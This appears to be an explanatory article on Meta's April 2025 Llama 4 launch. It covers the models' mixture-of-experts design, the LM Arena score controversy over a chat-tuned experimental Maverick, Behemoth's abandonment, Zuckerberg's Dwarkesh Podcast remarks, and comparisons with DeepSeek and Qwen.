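# The Llama 4 launch of April 2025 and Mark Zuckerberg's second Dwarkesh Podcast interview

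## What did Meta announce with Llama 4, and how much of it was delivered?

Meta announced Llama 4, a family of AI models, on 5 April 2025. It released two of the models that day, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, and previewed a much larger third one, Behemoth. A dispute over a leaderboard score soon overshadowed the launch. On 29 April, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, answered questions about the models in his second interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

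Like the earlier Llamas, these are large language models, which produce text by predicting it piece by piece. Scout and Maverick are also open-weight, meaning that people outside Meta can download the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and run the models on their own machines. Zuckerberg calls this "open source", though Llama's licence sets conditions on use.

By late 2024, Llama powered Meta's AI assistant, its text tools for advertisers and the assistant in its Ray-Ban glasses, and outsiders had downloaded the models more than 600 million times, according to Fortune (2024). On an earnings call in January 2025, quoted in Fortune (2025), Zuckerberg told investors that Llama 3 had aimed to make open source competitive with closed models, and that "our goal for Llama 4 is to lead". He added that a "Llama 4 Mini" had finished pretraining, the first phase of learning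 from raw data. He said the larger model and the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were "looking good too".

Kalley Huang reported in The Information that Meta had delayed Llama 4 at least twice. Her two sources, unnamed people inside or near the company, said that the model had fallen short of Meta's hopes on technical benchmarks, particularly in reasoning and mathematics, and that Meta worried about the model's ability to hold humanlike voice conversations. Reuters relayed the story on Friday 4 April, in Priyanka.G's *Meta nears release of new AI model Llama 4 this month* (2025), and warned that the date could slip again. Meta released the models the next day.

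### The three models

The specifications below come from Meta's launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025). The shares are simple division.

| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Share active | Experts | Rivals Meta claimed to beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 17 billion | 109 billion | 15.6% | 16 | Gemma 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Mistral 3.1 |
| Maverick | 17 billion | 400 billion | 4.3% | 128 | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
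| Behemoth | 288 billion | about 2 trillion | 14.4% | 16 | GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.0 Pro |

The gap between active and total parameters comes from a design called mixture of experts, which Meta had not used in a Llama before. An ordinary "dense" model uses every parameter to process every token (a piece of text or image). In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to only a few of them. The router learns during training which experts to send each token to, and nobody assigns the experts their subjects. Maverick alternates dense layers with mixture-of-experts layers. Each mixture-of-experts layer has one shared expert, which processes every token, and 128 routed experts, only one of which processes a given token.

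Computation per token depends mainly on the active parameters, while memory depends on the total, because the model may use any of its experts for the next token. Scout and Maverick therefore require roughly the same computation per token, but Maverick requires almost four times as much memory.

The hardware a developer needs depends on how much memory the model takes up. Meta advertised Scout as fitting on a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, if each parameter is stored in 4 bits. At that size, Scout's 109 billion parameters take up about 55 gigabytes, leaving about 25 for the model's working data, which grows with the length of the input. At 16 bits per parameter, a common format for model weights, Scout would need 218 gigabytes, or three chips. Maverick needs 200 gigabytes even at 4 bits, so Meta described it as fitting on one H100 host, a server that normally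 has eight of these chips. Behemoth would need about 1,000 gigabytes at 4 bits, more than the 640 that such a server has.

Behemoth's main use at launch was as a "teacher" for distillation, in which a smaller "student" model trains to imitate a larger model's outputs. Ordinary training gives the student only the token that came next in the text, which Meta calls the hard target. The teacher adds a soft target, which is its probabilities for all the tokens that might have come next. These probabilities also show which other tokens were plausible. Meta's loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) shifted the weight between the two targets as training went on. Meta computed most of the soft targets during Behemoth's own pretraining, a method it calls codistillation, which avoided a separate run of the model over the same data.

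Zuckerberg later said the appeal of distillation was getting perhaps 90 or 95% of a big model's intelligence in a model a tenth of the size. This was a rule of thumb for the technique, not a measurement of Maverick against Behemoth. Maverick has a fifth of Behemoth's total parameters and about 6% of its active ones.

Meta trained the Llama 4 family on more than 30 trillion tokens, over twice the Llama 3 total, and mixed text with images and video frames from the start of pretraining instead of attaching a vision system later. In the second stage, a model learns from examples to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Meta used older Llama models to grade these examples and removed the ones rated too easy, cutting more than half of the data for Maverick and 95% for Behemoth. Meta said that too much training on set examples made a model explore less during reinforcement learning, the later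 phase in which it tries out answers and is rewarded for good ones, and that this hurt reasoning, coding and mathematics most.

Meta advertised a context window of 10 million tokens for Scout, up from 128,000 in Llama 3. The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, and 10 million tokens is several million English words. But Meta had trained Scout on inputs of only 256,000 tokens, so using the full window relied on the model generalising to inputs about 39 times longer than any in its training.

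Meta made two changes to help with this. Language models usually mark each token with its position, and they tend to perform poorly at positions beyond those used in training. Scout omits the position marks in some of its attention layers, the parts of the network that relate each token to earlier ones. It also rescales attention when it runs on long inputs.

As evidence, Meta reported that Scout could find a planted passage in a very long text and that it predicted code well across 10 million tokens. Neither test requires much understanding of the whole text, since a model can find one sentence without connecting it to anything else. A harder test has the model use a grammar book to translate to and from Kalamang, a small language of western New Guinea. On Meta's *Llama 4* model page, Scout translated into Kalamang no better with the whole book (a score of 39.7) than with half of it (42.2).

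Meta based its claims about Llama 4 on benchmarks it chose, comparing the models with rivals from Google, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic. For Scout and Maverick, it cited "a broad range of widely reported benchmarks". It also said Maverick was comparable to the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 on reasoning and coding with less than half the active parameters, and reported that an "experimental chat version" scored 1417 on the LM Arena leaderboard. Its claim for Behemoth was narrower, covering several science and mathematics tests, including MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond. Developers could download Scout and Maverick to check Meta's claims, but they could not do the same for Behemoth, which was still in training.

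### Behemoth, the reasoning model and Little Llama

Three and a half weeks after the launch Zuckerberg went through the unfinished part of the family with Dwarkesh Patel, in the episode *Mark Zuckerberg*. "We announced four models and released the first two," he said. The launch post had named three, and he did not list his four, but he went on to describe three models still to come:

- Behemoth was "coming up", with no date.
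- A small model with the internal name "Little Llama" would follow "probably over the next few months". It was to match the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the most popular of that generation.
- The reasoning model would "come out at some point".

The last of these is vague for something that was "looking good" in January. Zuckerberg's defence was that people using a consumer product do not want to wait half a minute for an answer, so speed and cost mattered more to Meta than the best score in mathematics.

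Zuckerberg sounded both proud of Behemoth and puzzled by it. He said it would be Meta's first model "sort of at the frontier" and put it at more than two trillion parameters, though the launch post had said nearly two trillion. Meta had needed to build new infrastructure just to finish training it, and was still "trying to figure out how to make that useful for people". His best suggestion was that developers would distil it into a smaller model, which was realistic given how much memory Behemoth needs. Few people would therefore have run it directly, even if all had gone well.

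In mid-May the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta was delaying Behemoth. Its internal target had moved from April to June and then to "fall or later". Meta delayed the model because engineers were struggling to improve its capabilities substantially, according to Nusca's summary, *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (2025). Senior executives blamed the team that had built Llama 4, and the delays had raised doubts inside Meta about where its AI spending was going. Meta did not comment. It had never publicly committed to a release date, so it missed no public deadline.

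The fullest technical explanation is from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres. In July Dylan Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025), in *Meta Superintelligence*, set out what they believed had gone wrong:

- **Attention in chunks.** In standard attention every token can draw on all earlier ones, so doubling the input roughly quadruples the work. To handle long inputs cheaply, Meta cut the text into fixed blocks, and in most layers the first token of a block could not see anything before it. A reasoning model writes out long chains of intermediate steps, and those chains run across the boundaries.
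- **A change of router.** Normally the router picks experts for each token. Meta began with the reverse, in which the router picks tokens for each expert. With 1,600 tokens, 16 experts and an average of one expert per token, every expert gets exactly 100, which keeps the hardware evenly busy. But a model in use writes one token at a time, and then there is almost nothing to pick from. Meta switched to the normal method partway through, and SemiAnalysis thinks the result was clearly worse than if it had used that method throughout.
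- **Data.** Also in mid-run, Meta moved from public collections of web pages to the output of its own web crawler, and had trouble cleaning it and removing duplicates.
- **Coordination.** Research groups pulled in different directions with nobody to decide between them, and some design choices went into the model without proper tests of their effect.

This diagnosis comes from an outside firm, not Meta, but it fits the other reports, and the first item would also help explain the missing reasoning model. Dylan Patel and colleagues add that Meta lacked the long-input tests that would have exposed the problem early. They think distillation saved part of the investment, because Scout and Maverick could learn from Behemoth's outputs without sharing all of its design.

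Work on Behemoth ended in stages, according to reports that relied almost entirely on unnamed sources. In July the New York Times reported that Alexandr Wang, Meta's new chief AI officer, and a few colleagues had discussed abandoning Behemoth for a closed model. OODA Loop's *Meta's New Superintelligence Lab Is Discussing Major A.I. Strategy Changes* attributes this to two people with knowledge of the matter. Analytics India Magazine's summary of the Times report says Meta had finished training Behemoth, held it back because of poor internal performance, and then stopped testing it. A Meta spokesperson addressed only the question of openness, telling TechCrunch that the company's position was "unchanged" and that it had never released everything it developed. BusinessGhana republished the TechCrunch article as *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*.

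In August the Times reported that Wang's team had abandoned Behemoth and was building a new model from scratch, according to Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Plans To Shake Up Meta's AI Efforts, Again* (2025). At the end of that month, the Financial Times report *Zuckerberg's AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave* said only that Meta was no longer actively working on a public release. By December Bloomberg was reporting that Zuckerberg had scrapped the model "in pursuit of something new", a phrase Jay Peters quoted in The Verge.

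Meta released none of the three models as part of Llama 4. Its Llama 4 page, in a version that lists products from August 2026, offers two downloads, Scout and Maverick. Fortune (2026) called Llama 4 Meta's last AI model before Muse Spark, which came out in April 2026 under a new name and from a new organisation. The nearest thing to Little Llama is Muse Glimmer, a group of open models small enough for a laptop, which Meta launched in August 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*).

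### The 2025 reorganisation

Meta began reorganizing its AI staff within weeks of the interview. In May, chief product officer Chris Cox told employees in a memo that the company was splitting one large AI team into smaller ones. Maginative's *Meta Splits AI Division to Speed Up Product Rollouts Amid Talent Exodus* noted at the time that Meta still had no reasoning model.

Meta spent far more in June, when it bought a large stake in Scale AI, a company that labels and produces training data, and hired its chief executive, Wang. Meta confirmed the investment to TechCrunch, in *Scale AI confirms ‘significant’ investment from Meta* (2025), and said that Wang would work on its "superintelligence efforts", meaning work on AI well beyond human ability. The announcement gave no price. The usual figure, $14.3 billion for 49%, came from two people who spoke to Reuters, according to SiliconANGLE's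 *Scale AI CEO Alexandr Wang departs to join Meta* (2025). Axios, in *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), also cited unnamed sources for a price of around $15 billion and described the shares as non-voting. Both figures are consistent with the $15.1 billion that Meta put into non-marketable equity that quarter, including the Scale stake, according to VectorShift's summary of the earnings call.

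On 30 June Zuckerberg told staff that he was combining the company's AI work in a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, with Wang as chief AI officer. Nat Friedman, a former head of the software site GitHub, would lead AI products and applied research. The organisation combined the existing model, product and research teams with a new lab that would develop the next generation of models. Goldman (2025), who obtained the memo, reports in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org* that Zuckerberg also named 11 researchers he had hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Seven weeks later Meta divided the organisation into four groups for research, superintelligence, products and infrastructure. The Information, cited by Capital Brief, counted this as the fourth restructuring of Meta's AI work in six months.

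Zuckerberg told staff the reason for all this was that "developing superintelligence is coming into sight". Dylan Patel and colleagues pointed instead to Meta losing its lead in open-weight models to DeepSeek, and saw the Scale purchase as a direct response to Llama 4's data problems. People who spoke to CNBC for a December 2025 report, which Newsio (2025) reposted, blamed the Llama 4 release for the shake-up and said it was also why Cox lost oversight of the AI division.

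## Why did Maverick's LM Arena score cause a controversy?

Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick with a score of 1417 on LM Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by users' votes. The score put Maverick second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it came from a special chat version that people could not download. When LM Arena tested the downloadable Maverick, it ranked about 32nd.

Critics accused Meta of three things, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. Meta entered a version tuned for chat, and said so. It also tested many private versions on the site before the launch, although researchers and LM Arena disagree about how much this can raise a score. Meta denied the third accusation, that it had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions.

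### How LM Arena turns votes into scores

A visitor to LM Arena types in a question and gets answers from two anonymous models. The site reveals the models' names only after the visitor votes for the better answer. LM Arena calls each contest a battle.

Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. LM Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives every competitor a strength. If two models have strengths A and B, the first should win with probability A/(A + B). LM Arena finds the strengths that best fit all the votes together, then converts them to a scale like the one for chess ratings. (Meta and many reporters call the result an "Elo" score, after the chess system that LM Arena used at first.) On this scale, a model's expected win rate depends only on d, its lead over the opponent in points:

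expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Two models with equal scores should each win half the time, and a model with a 400-point lead should win about 91% of battles. The experimental Maverick scored 1417 and the released one about 1273, a difference of 144 points. The formula gives 1/(1 + 10^(−144/400)), so voters would have preferred the experimental version in about 70% of battles between the two. This is approximate because the scores date from about a week apart, and every score moves a little as new votes and models come in.

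### The version behind the 1417

Meta disclosed only in passing that the score belonged to a different version. In Meta's launch announcement on X, Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, wrote that Maverick had a best-in-class ratio of performance to cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". He did not explain how that version differed from the one Meta was releasing.

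Even a careful reader like the software developer Simon Willison at first missed that the Maverick on the leaderboard was a different model from the one Meta had released. His *Initial impressions of Llama 4* reported that Maverick was in second place, and he added a correction when he learned of the difference. He later told The Verge for *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) that the score was "completely worthless to me", because he could not use the model that had earned it.

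Other researchers found a note in Meta's documents that the version on LM Arena was "optimized for conversationality". TechCrunch reported this first. Meta's spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one "also performs well on LMArena".

Two days after the launch, LM Arena said in a statement reposted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the entry, listed as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, to please human voters. LM Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and promised to add the downloadable Maverick and update its policies.

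The complaint was that people looking at the leaderboard could not tell that the result did not apply to the free download. LM Arena did not say that Meta had broken a rule. Its rules did not expressly forbid customised models, according to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name.

The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the downloadable version was in 32nd place by 12 April. In the 29 April podcast, Patel put it at 35th. Small differences in rank often mean little, because neighbouring models often have nearly the same score. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) checked 394 gaps between neighbours on a different leaderboard and found that 391 were too small to show which model was better. A gap of 144 points is far too large to leave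 that in doubt.

### Length, formatting and emoji

The published battles show how Meta's tuning had affected Maverick's answers. The Decoder reported that they were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. People who tried Maverick on other services found that it behaved quite differently, even with the instructions Meta recommended. In Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark*, a reporter who read through the battles was baffled that voters kept choosing answers that were wordy and often wrong. This was one reporter's impression, not a systematic count of errors.

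LM Arena already had a tool called style control for separating style from content. It adds features such as length and formatting to the statistical model as possible reasons for a vote. If voters generally prefer longer answers, the calculation attributes some of a wordy model's wins to length and lowers its score. With style control on, the experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth, with an adjusted score of 1307.

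LM Arena also built a version that accounted for emoji and tone. One of Google's Gemini models labeled the tone of each answer on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Adding these features to style control lowered the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 in the ranking and raised Anthropic's more subdued Claude 3.7.

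LM Arena warned that a positive tone might go along with better answers. If so, controlling for tone would also remove some real quality. The experimental Maverick still ranked fifth after the adjustment for length and formatting, far above the released version's unadjusted rank, so length and formatting probably account for only part of the difference between the versions.

### Choosing among private versions

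At the end of April, the controversy widened from Maverick to the leaderboard itself. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) argued that LM Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. The research team included researchers at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard.

The researchers analysed about two million past battles, along with leaderboard records from January 2024 to April 2025. To find unreleased models, they also ran about 5,800 battles of their own between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They counted 27 private versions from Meta, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. Another 16 from Meta were on LM Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks, bringing Meta's total to 43. The method is imprecise, since a model can misidentify its maker, and the period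 happened to include Meta's preparations for Llama 4.

Testing many versions can raise a score even if none is better than the others. Every score contains some luck, because it depends on which visitors vote and what they ask. A company that enters 27 equally good versions and keeps the top scorer will probably keep one that was lucky. The paper approximates the expected gain as:

expected gain = s × √(2 ln N)

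Here N is the number of versions and s is the typical spread of their scores. With 3,000 votes per version, luck alone gives a spread of about 6.3 points. If the versions also differ in quality, the spread is wider and the gain is larger.

LM Arena replied that the effect was small. The two sides' figures rest on different assumptions:

| Estimate | Versions tested | Are the versions equally good? | Gain in points |
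|---|---|---|---|
| LM Arena, with 3,000 votes | 50 | Not stated | about 11 |
| Singh and colleagues, formula with 3,000 votes | 50 | Yes | about 18 |
| Singh and colleagues, formula with 3,000 votes | 50 | No, quality varies by about 20 points | more than 55 |
| Singh and colleagues, simulation in the main text | 20 | No | about 50 |
| Singh and colleagues, summary of the same simulation | 10 | No | about 100 |

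The last two rows contradict each other, though both come from the same version of the paper. LM Arena had objected to the figure of 100, saying that the researchers had chosen the spread in quality arbitrarily. It also said it was working with them on corrections. The paper's appendix supports the gain of 50 from 20 versions, so the 100 looks like a leftover from an earlier draft.

When luck is the only factor, the two sides' estimates are fairly close. The formula slightly overestimates the gain, and an exact calculation for 50 equally good versions gives about 14 points, compared with LM Arena's 11. LM Arena added that this gain shrinks towards zero as new users vote on the published model. This is correct because the new votes played no part in choosing that model.

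The main disagreement is over versions that really differ. In that case voters do prefer the winner, and more votes will not erase its advantage. LM Arena considers this a benefit because the site helps companies find their best models, but Singh and colleagues consider it unfair to a competitor that enters only one. LM Arena's defence is weaker in Maverick's case because Meta did not release the version that had scored so well.

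Private testing also cannot explain most of the 144-point gap between the two Mavericks. With 27 versions, the paper's formula gives a gain of about 16 points if all were equally good, or about 54 if their quality varied by 20 points. Most of the gap must come from differences in how Meta tuned the two models.

To test the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models ranked between them. LM Arena pointed out that the error margins, around 20 points each way, overlapped, so the scores gave no reason to think that the copies differed. But the researchers already knew the copies were identical. Their point was that a company allowed to publish only the higher score would still have moved up four places. In a second test, two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and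 1097, with nine models between them.

A company gains less from testing many versions of a model when the versions are similar. On benchmarks with fixed questions, related models tend to get the same questions right. Yang and Chen calculated that, in the scenarios they considered, 27 related versions were equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones. This applies only loosely to LM Arena, where each model gets a different mix of questions and voters.

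LM Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for, and that Cohere had tested nine since January. The researchers wanted a cap on private versions and a ban on withholding scores. LM Arena agreed to neither, but planned to label a score "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once. The label would stay until the model had collected 2,000 new votes after its release. Meta had tested 27 versions, so it would probably have received the label.

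### The accusation about test questions

A rumour also spread that Meta had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions. Many benchmarks use a fixed set of questions, so a model trained on the answers can score well without being able to solve similar problems. Al-Dahle rejected the claim, saying "that's simply not true and we would never do that". He thought people were seeing uneven quality because the services running Llama 4 had not finished setting it up.

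The Verge reported the accusation as a rumour and gave no evidence for it. The LM Arena affair is not evidence for it either, because users there write their own questions and there is no official list of answers. Al-Dahle's explanation also does not account for the gap on LM Arena, which arose because Meta had entered a different model.

A milder way to train for LM Arena is to use the prompts its users send. Users often ask similar things, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word the next month. Developers receive the prompts sent to their models, so testing more versions gives them more training data. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on such data, its score on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose by as much as a relative 112%, while its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed about the same. LM Arena objected that this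 result does not show how much a model would gain on the real leaderboard, because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI judge.

### What Zuckerberg and LeCun said

When Patel mentioned Maverick's low rank on LM Arena during the podcast, Zuckerberg said that such benchmarks often measure things ordinary people do not do with Meta's products. He said that optimising for them too much had "led us astray" and had not produced the best product or the most use, and that many were "quite easily gameable". He called Claude 3.7 Sonnet a great model but said it was nowhere near the top of LM Arena, while Meta's team had found it "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that could rank there. He said the released model ranked lower because it had no such tuning.

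Meta would instead judge its models mainly by how people used its products. Patel asked whether any objective measure could capture that and compare Llama with its rivals. "Our benchmark is basically user value in Meta AI," Zuckerberg replied, referring to the company's assistant. Patel objected that user value could not be compared across models. Zuckerberg said Meta might be able to run other companies' models in its product to make the comparison.

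Zuckerberg's criticism of LM Arena is reasonable, and the site's own findings on tone and style support it. But he did not mention that Meta had used the score to promote Maverick three and a half weeks earlier. The launch announcement also cited the score as evidence of Maverick's performance for its cost, although the price and the score belonged to different models. It is odd that Meta tested 27 versions on the site just before the launch if it had already learned that chasing such scores led it astray.

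The alternative Zuckerberg proposed also has a weakness, because only Meta can see how much value people get from Meta AI, and usage depends partly on where Meta places the assistant. He said in the same interview that people used it most in WhatsApp, which Meta owns. Outsiders can at least inspect LM Arena's battles and argue about its method, as they did in April.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a more damaging account. He told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better scores. Meta had acknowledged a special version only for LM Arena, so LeCun's account suggests that the practice went further. He was senior enough to have heard what happened, but he did not lead the team that built Llama 4, and he had left Meta by the time the interview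 appeared. His account does not support the rumour about test questions, because a company can pick a different model for each benchmark without training any of them on the answers.

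## Was Llama 4 behind DeepSeek and Qwen, and what did Zuckerberg say about China?

Maverick performed about as well as the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, but worse than the update DeepSeek released in March 2025, less than two weeks before Meta's launch. Qwen3, which Alibaba released at the end of April, beat Maverick on most tests in Alibaba's own comparison. Llama 4 did cost less to run than DeepSeek's models and, unlike them, could take in images. Zuckerberg stressed both advantages on the podcast and argued that US export controls were holding DeepSeek back.

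### The Chinese models

DeepSeek's V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, like Llama 4. In January 2025 the company followed it with R1, a reasoning model of the same size. R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on reasoning and cost much less to train, according to the review *LLMs4All* (2025). Alibaba, a Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen family of models. Qwen3 has eight models, and the largest, Qwen3-235B, is Maverick's natural competitor.

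| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Input | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 17 billion | 109 billion | 55 GB | Text and images | Meta's own |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17 billion | 400 billion | 200 GB | Text and images | Meta's own |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 37 billion | 671 billion | 336 GB | Text | MIT (V3 since March 2025) |
| Qwen3-235B | 22 billion | 235 billion | 118 GB | Text | Apache 2.0 |

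Maverick needs less than half as much computation per token as DeepSeek and about 60% as much memory. It needs slightly less computation than Qwen3 but far more memory.

The MIT and Apache licences let anyone use, change and sell a model, as long as they keep the licence notice. DeepSeek (2025) moved V3 to the MIT licence with the March update. Lambert (2026) points out in *Open Language Models* that Llama 4's licence has more conditions, including a "Built with Llama" label, the word "Llama" in the names of derived models and an acceptable use policy.

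### Independent tests of Scout and Maverick

The Decoder reported Llama 4's first results on the "Intelligence Index", which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from seven tests of reasoning, coding and mathematics. Maverick scored 49 and Scout 36. DeepSeek's updated V3 had the highest score among the non-reasoning models compared, at 53, and GPT-4o scored 50. Maverick scored higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

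Artificial Analysis soon revised the scores, because it had been marking some multiple-choice answers as wrong because of their phrasing. Maverick rose to 50 and Scout to 43. Maverick's three-point deficit to DeepSeek is small, given that a change in marking moved a model by seven points.

The gap in coding was much larger than the gap on the index. The Aider Polyglot test has 225 difficult exercises in six programming languages. A model gets two attempts at each and, before the second, sees which checks its code failed, according to *Aider Polyglot* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. DeepSeek's updated V3 solved 55%, according to the test's creator, Paul Gauthier, whose result Willison relayed. Maverick solved 16%, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*. The two figures are comparable because Epoch AI takes its numbers from Aider's own leaderboard.

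Epoch also combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index. Maverick scores 132 on it, level with DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B, a model with a fiftieth of Maverick's parameters. Qwen3-8B can work as a reasoning model, which may explain part of its score. Maverick ranked 15th of the 101 models Epoch was tracking when Meta released it.

Llama 4's worst results were in long-context reading, the ability Meta had advertised most heavily for Scout. Fiction.live, a site for interactive stories, tests whether a model can follow a plot, including tracking changes over time and separating what a character knows from what the reader knows. With stories of 120,000 tokens, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6% of questions correctly, Maverick 28.1% and Scout 15.6%.

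Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model, so it had an advantage. But Maverick also did no better than Meta's older Llama 3.3, and Scout did poorly at 120,000 tokens, less than half the length Meta had used in training it. These tests date from the first days after the launch, when some services may still have been running the models badly.

Price was Llama 4's clearest strength. Artificial Analysis found that Maverick's median price was $0.24 per million input tokens and $0.77 per million output tokens. That was less than DeepSeek V3's price and as little as a tenth of GPT-4o's. Scout cost $0.15 for input and $0.40 for output.

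Meta's own results showed Maverick beating GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 on images. These results hardly matter in a comparison with DeepSeek V3, which cannot process images.

### Alibaba's comparison

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) has the most detailed direct comparison of the three families. Alibaba, a competitor of Meta, produced the report and chose the tests, which include two in Chinese and none with images. The table shows some of the results, with a separate column for Qwen3's "thinking" mode, in which it works as a reasoning model.

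| Test | Maverick | DeepSeek V3 (December) | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 69.8 | 59.1 | 62.9 | 71.1 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 38.5 | 39.2 | 40.1 | 85.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.2 | 33.1 | 35.3 | 70.7 |
| CodeForces (programming contests, rating) | 712 | 1134 | 1387 | 2056 |
| Creative Writing | 61.3 | 74.0 | 80.4 | 84.6 |
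| INCLUDE (regional knowledge, 44 languages) | 80.9 | 76.7 | 75.6 | 78.7 |

With thinking switched off, Qwen3 beat Maverick on 15 of the 23 tests. Maverick won the other eight, mostly tests of knowledge, following instructions and languages other than English. It scored lowest of the five models on both writing tests, which is a little surprising because voters on LM Arena had liked the experimental version of Maverick so much.

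Alibaba also compared the base models, which have been pretrained but not yet tuned for chat. Qwen3-235B beat Maverick on 14 of 15 tests and lost the other by a hundredth of a point, so Maverick's deficit probably began in pretraining. Scout did no better against Qwen3-32B, which has less than a third of Scout's total parameters but almost twice as many active ones. Alibaba's table shows Scout slightly ahead on one of the 15 tests, although its text claims that Qwen3-32B won them all.

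Maverick won 11 of the 23 tests against the December version of DeepSeek V3 and lost 12. But Meta had claimed that Maverick was comparable to "the new DeepSeek v3" on reasoning and coding, and the March update was much stronger. DeepSeek's own figures, which Microsoft's *DeepSeek V3 0324* reproduces, show a rise from 59.1 to 68.4 on GPQA and from 39.6 to 59.4 on AIME. Meta's claim holds for science questions (GPQA), where Maverick scored 69.8. It fails for competition mathematics (AIME), where Maverick was about 21 points behind, and for coding on the Aider test.

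### Should ordinary models compete with reasoning models?

The same Qwen3 model scored 40.1 on AIME without thinking mode and 85.7 with it. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, scored 79.8. Ordinary models like Maverick will therefore rank far down in mathematics and coding on any list that also includes reasoning models.

Whether such a ranking is fair depends on what the user needs. Patel told Zuckerberg that the reasoning models o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash were beating Maverick on major benchmarks, and described them as in the same class. That is the right comparison for someone who wants a correct proof. But a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers (Alibaba allowed Qwen3 up to 38,912 for each AIME problem), and the user has to pay and wait for them. So Zuckerberg's defence of Maverick on speed and cost is reasonable for an assistant in a messaging app.

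Qwen3 weakened this defence. Its users can turn thinking on or off and limit its length, so they can choose between speed and accuracy within one model. Zuckerberg said on the podcast that he was optimistic about combining the two kinds of model over time, and credited Google with moving in that direction. The same week, Alibaba released Qwen3, which combines them, while Meta had no reasoning model to offer.

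### Zuckerberg on DeepSeek and export controls

Patel asked how worried Zuckerberg was about China, given that DeepSeek had less computing power than Meta and was arguably competitive with Llama. Zuckerberg replied that Llama 4 was "basically in the same ballpark on all the text stuff", and that its smaller size made it cheaper for the same intelligence. He said Meta was effectively leading on images and voice, because DeepSeek's models had neither. He put off a comparison with R1 until Meta's own reasoning model was ready.

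The tests support Zuckerberg on cost and images. On text, "same ballpark" is a fair description of how Llama 4 compared with DeepSeek's December V3, and of its place on the Artificial Analysis index. It is generous as a comparison with the updated V3, which solved more than three times as many of the Aider exercises as Llama 4 did.

Zuckerberg also predicted that people would "generally prefer to use the Llama 4 models", but they did not. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open-weight models on Hugging Face, the main site for downloading them. Qwen overtook Llama in total downloads in September 2025, and by March 2026 it had 942 million to Llama's 476 million. By February 2026, 69% of newly adapted models were based on Qwen and 11% on Meta's models, down from a peak of 44% for Meta in August 2024.

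Download counts are a rough measure. Automated systems fetch the same small models again and again, while a large company may download a model once and serve millions of people with it. But the figures for adapted models point the same way, and so does data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Meta's share of the open-weight text processed there fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later. (The data covers only the ten most-used open models each month, so "zero" means that no Llama was among them.)

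Zuckerberg's second argument was that US export controls on chips were "clearly working in a way". He said DeepSeek had made impressive low-level optimisations, but only because it had to use the weakened chips that Nvidia could legally sell in China. American labs did not need to do that work. He thought DeepSeek had no image or voice models because its engineers had spent their time on infrastructure.

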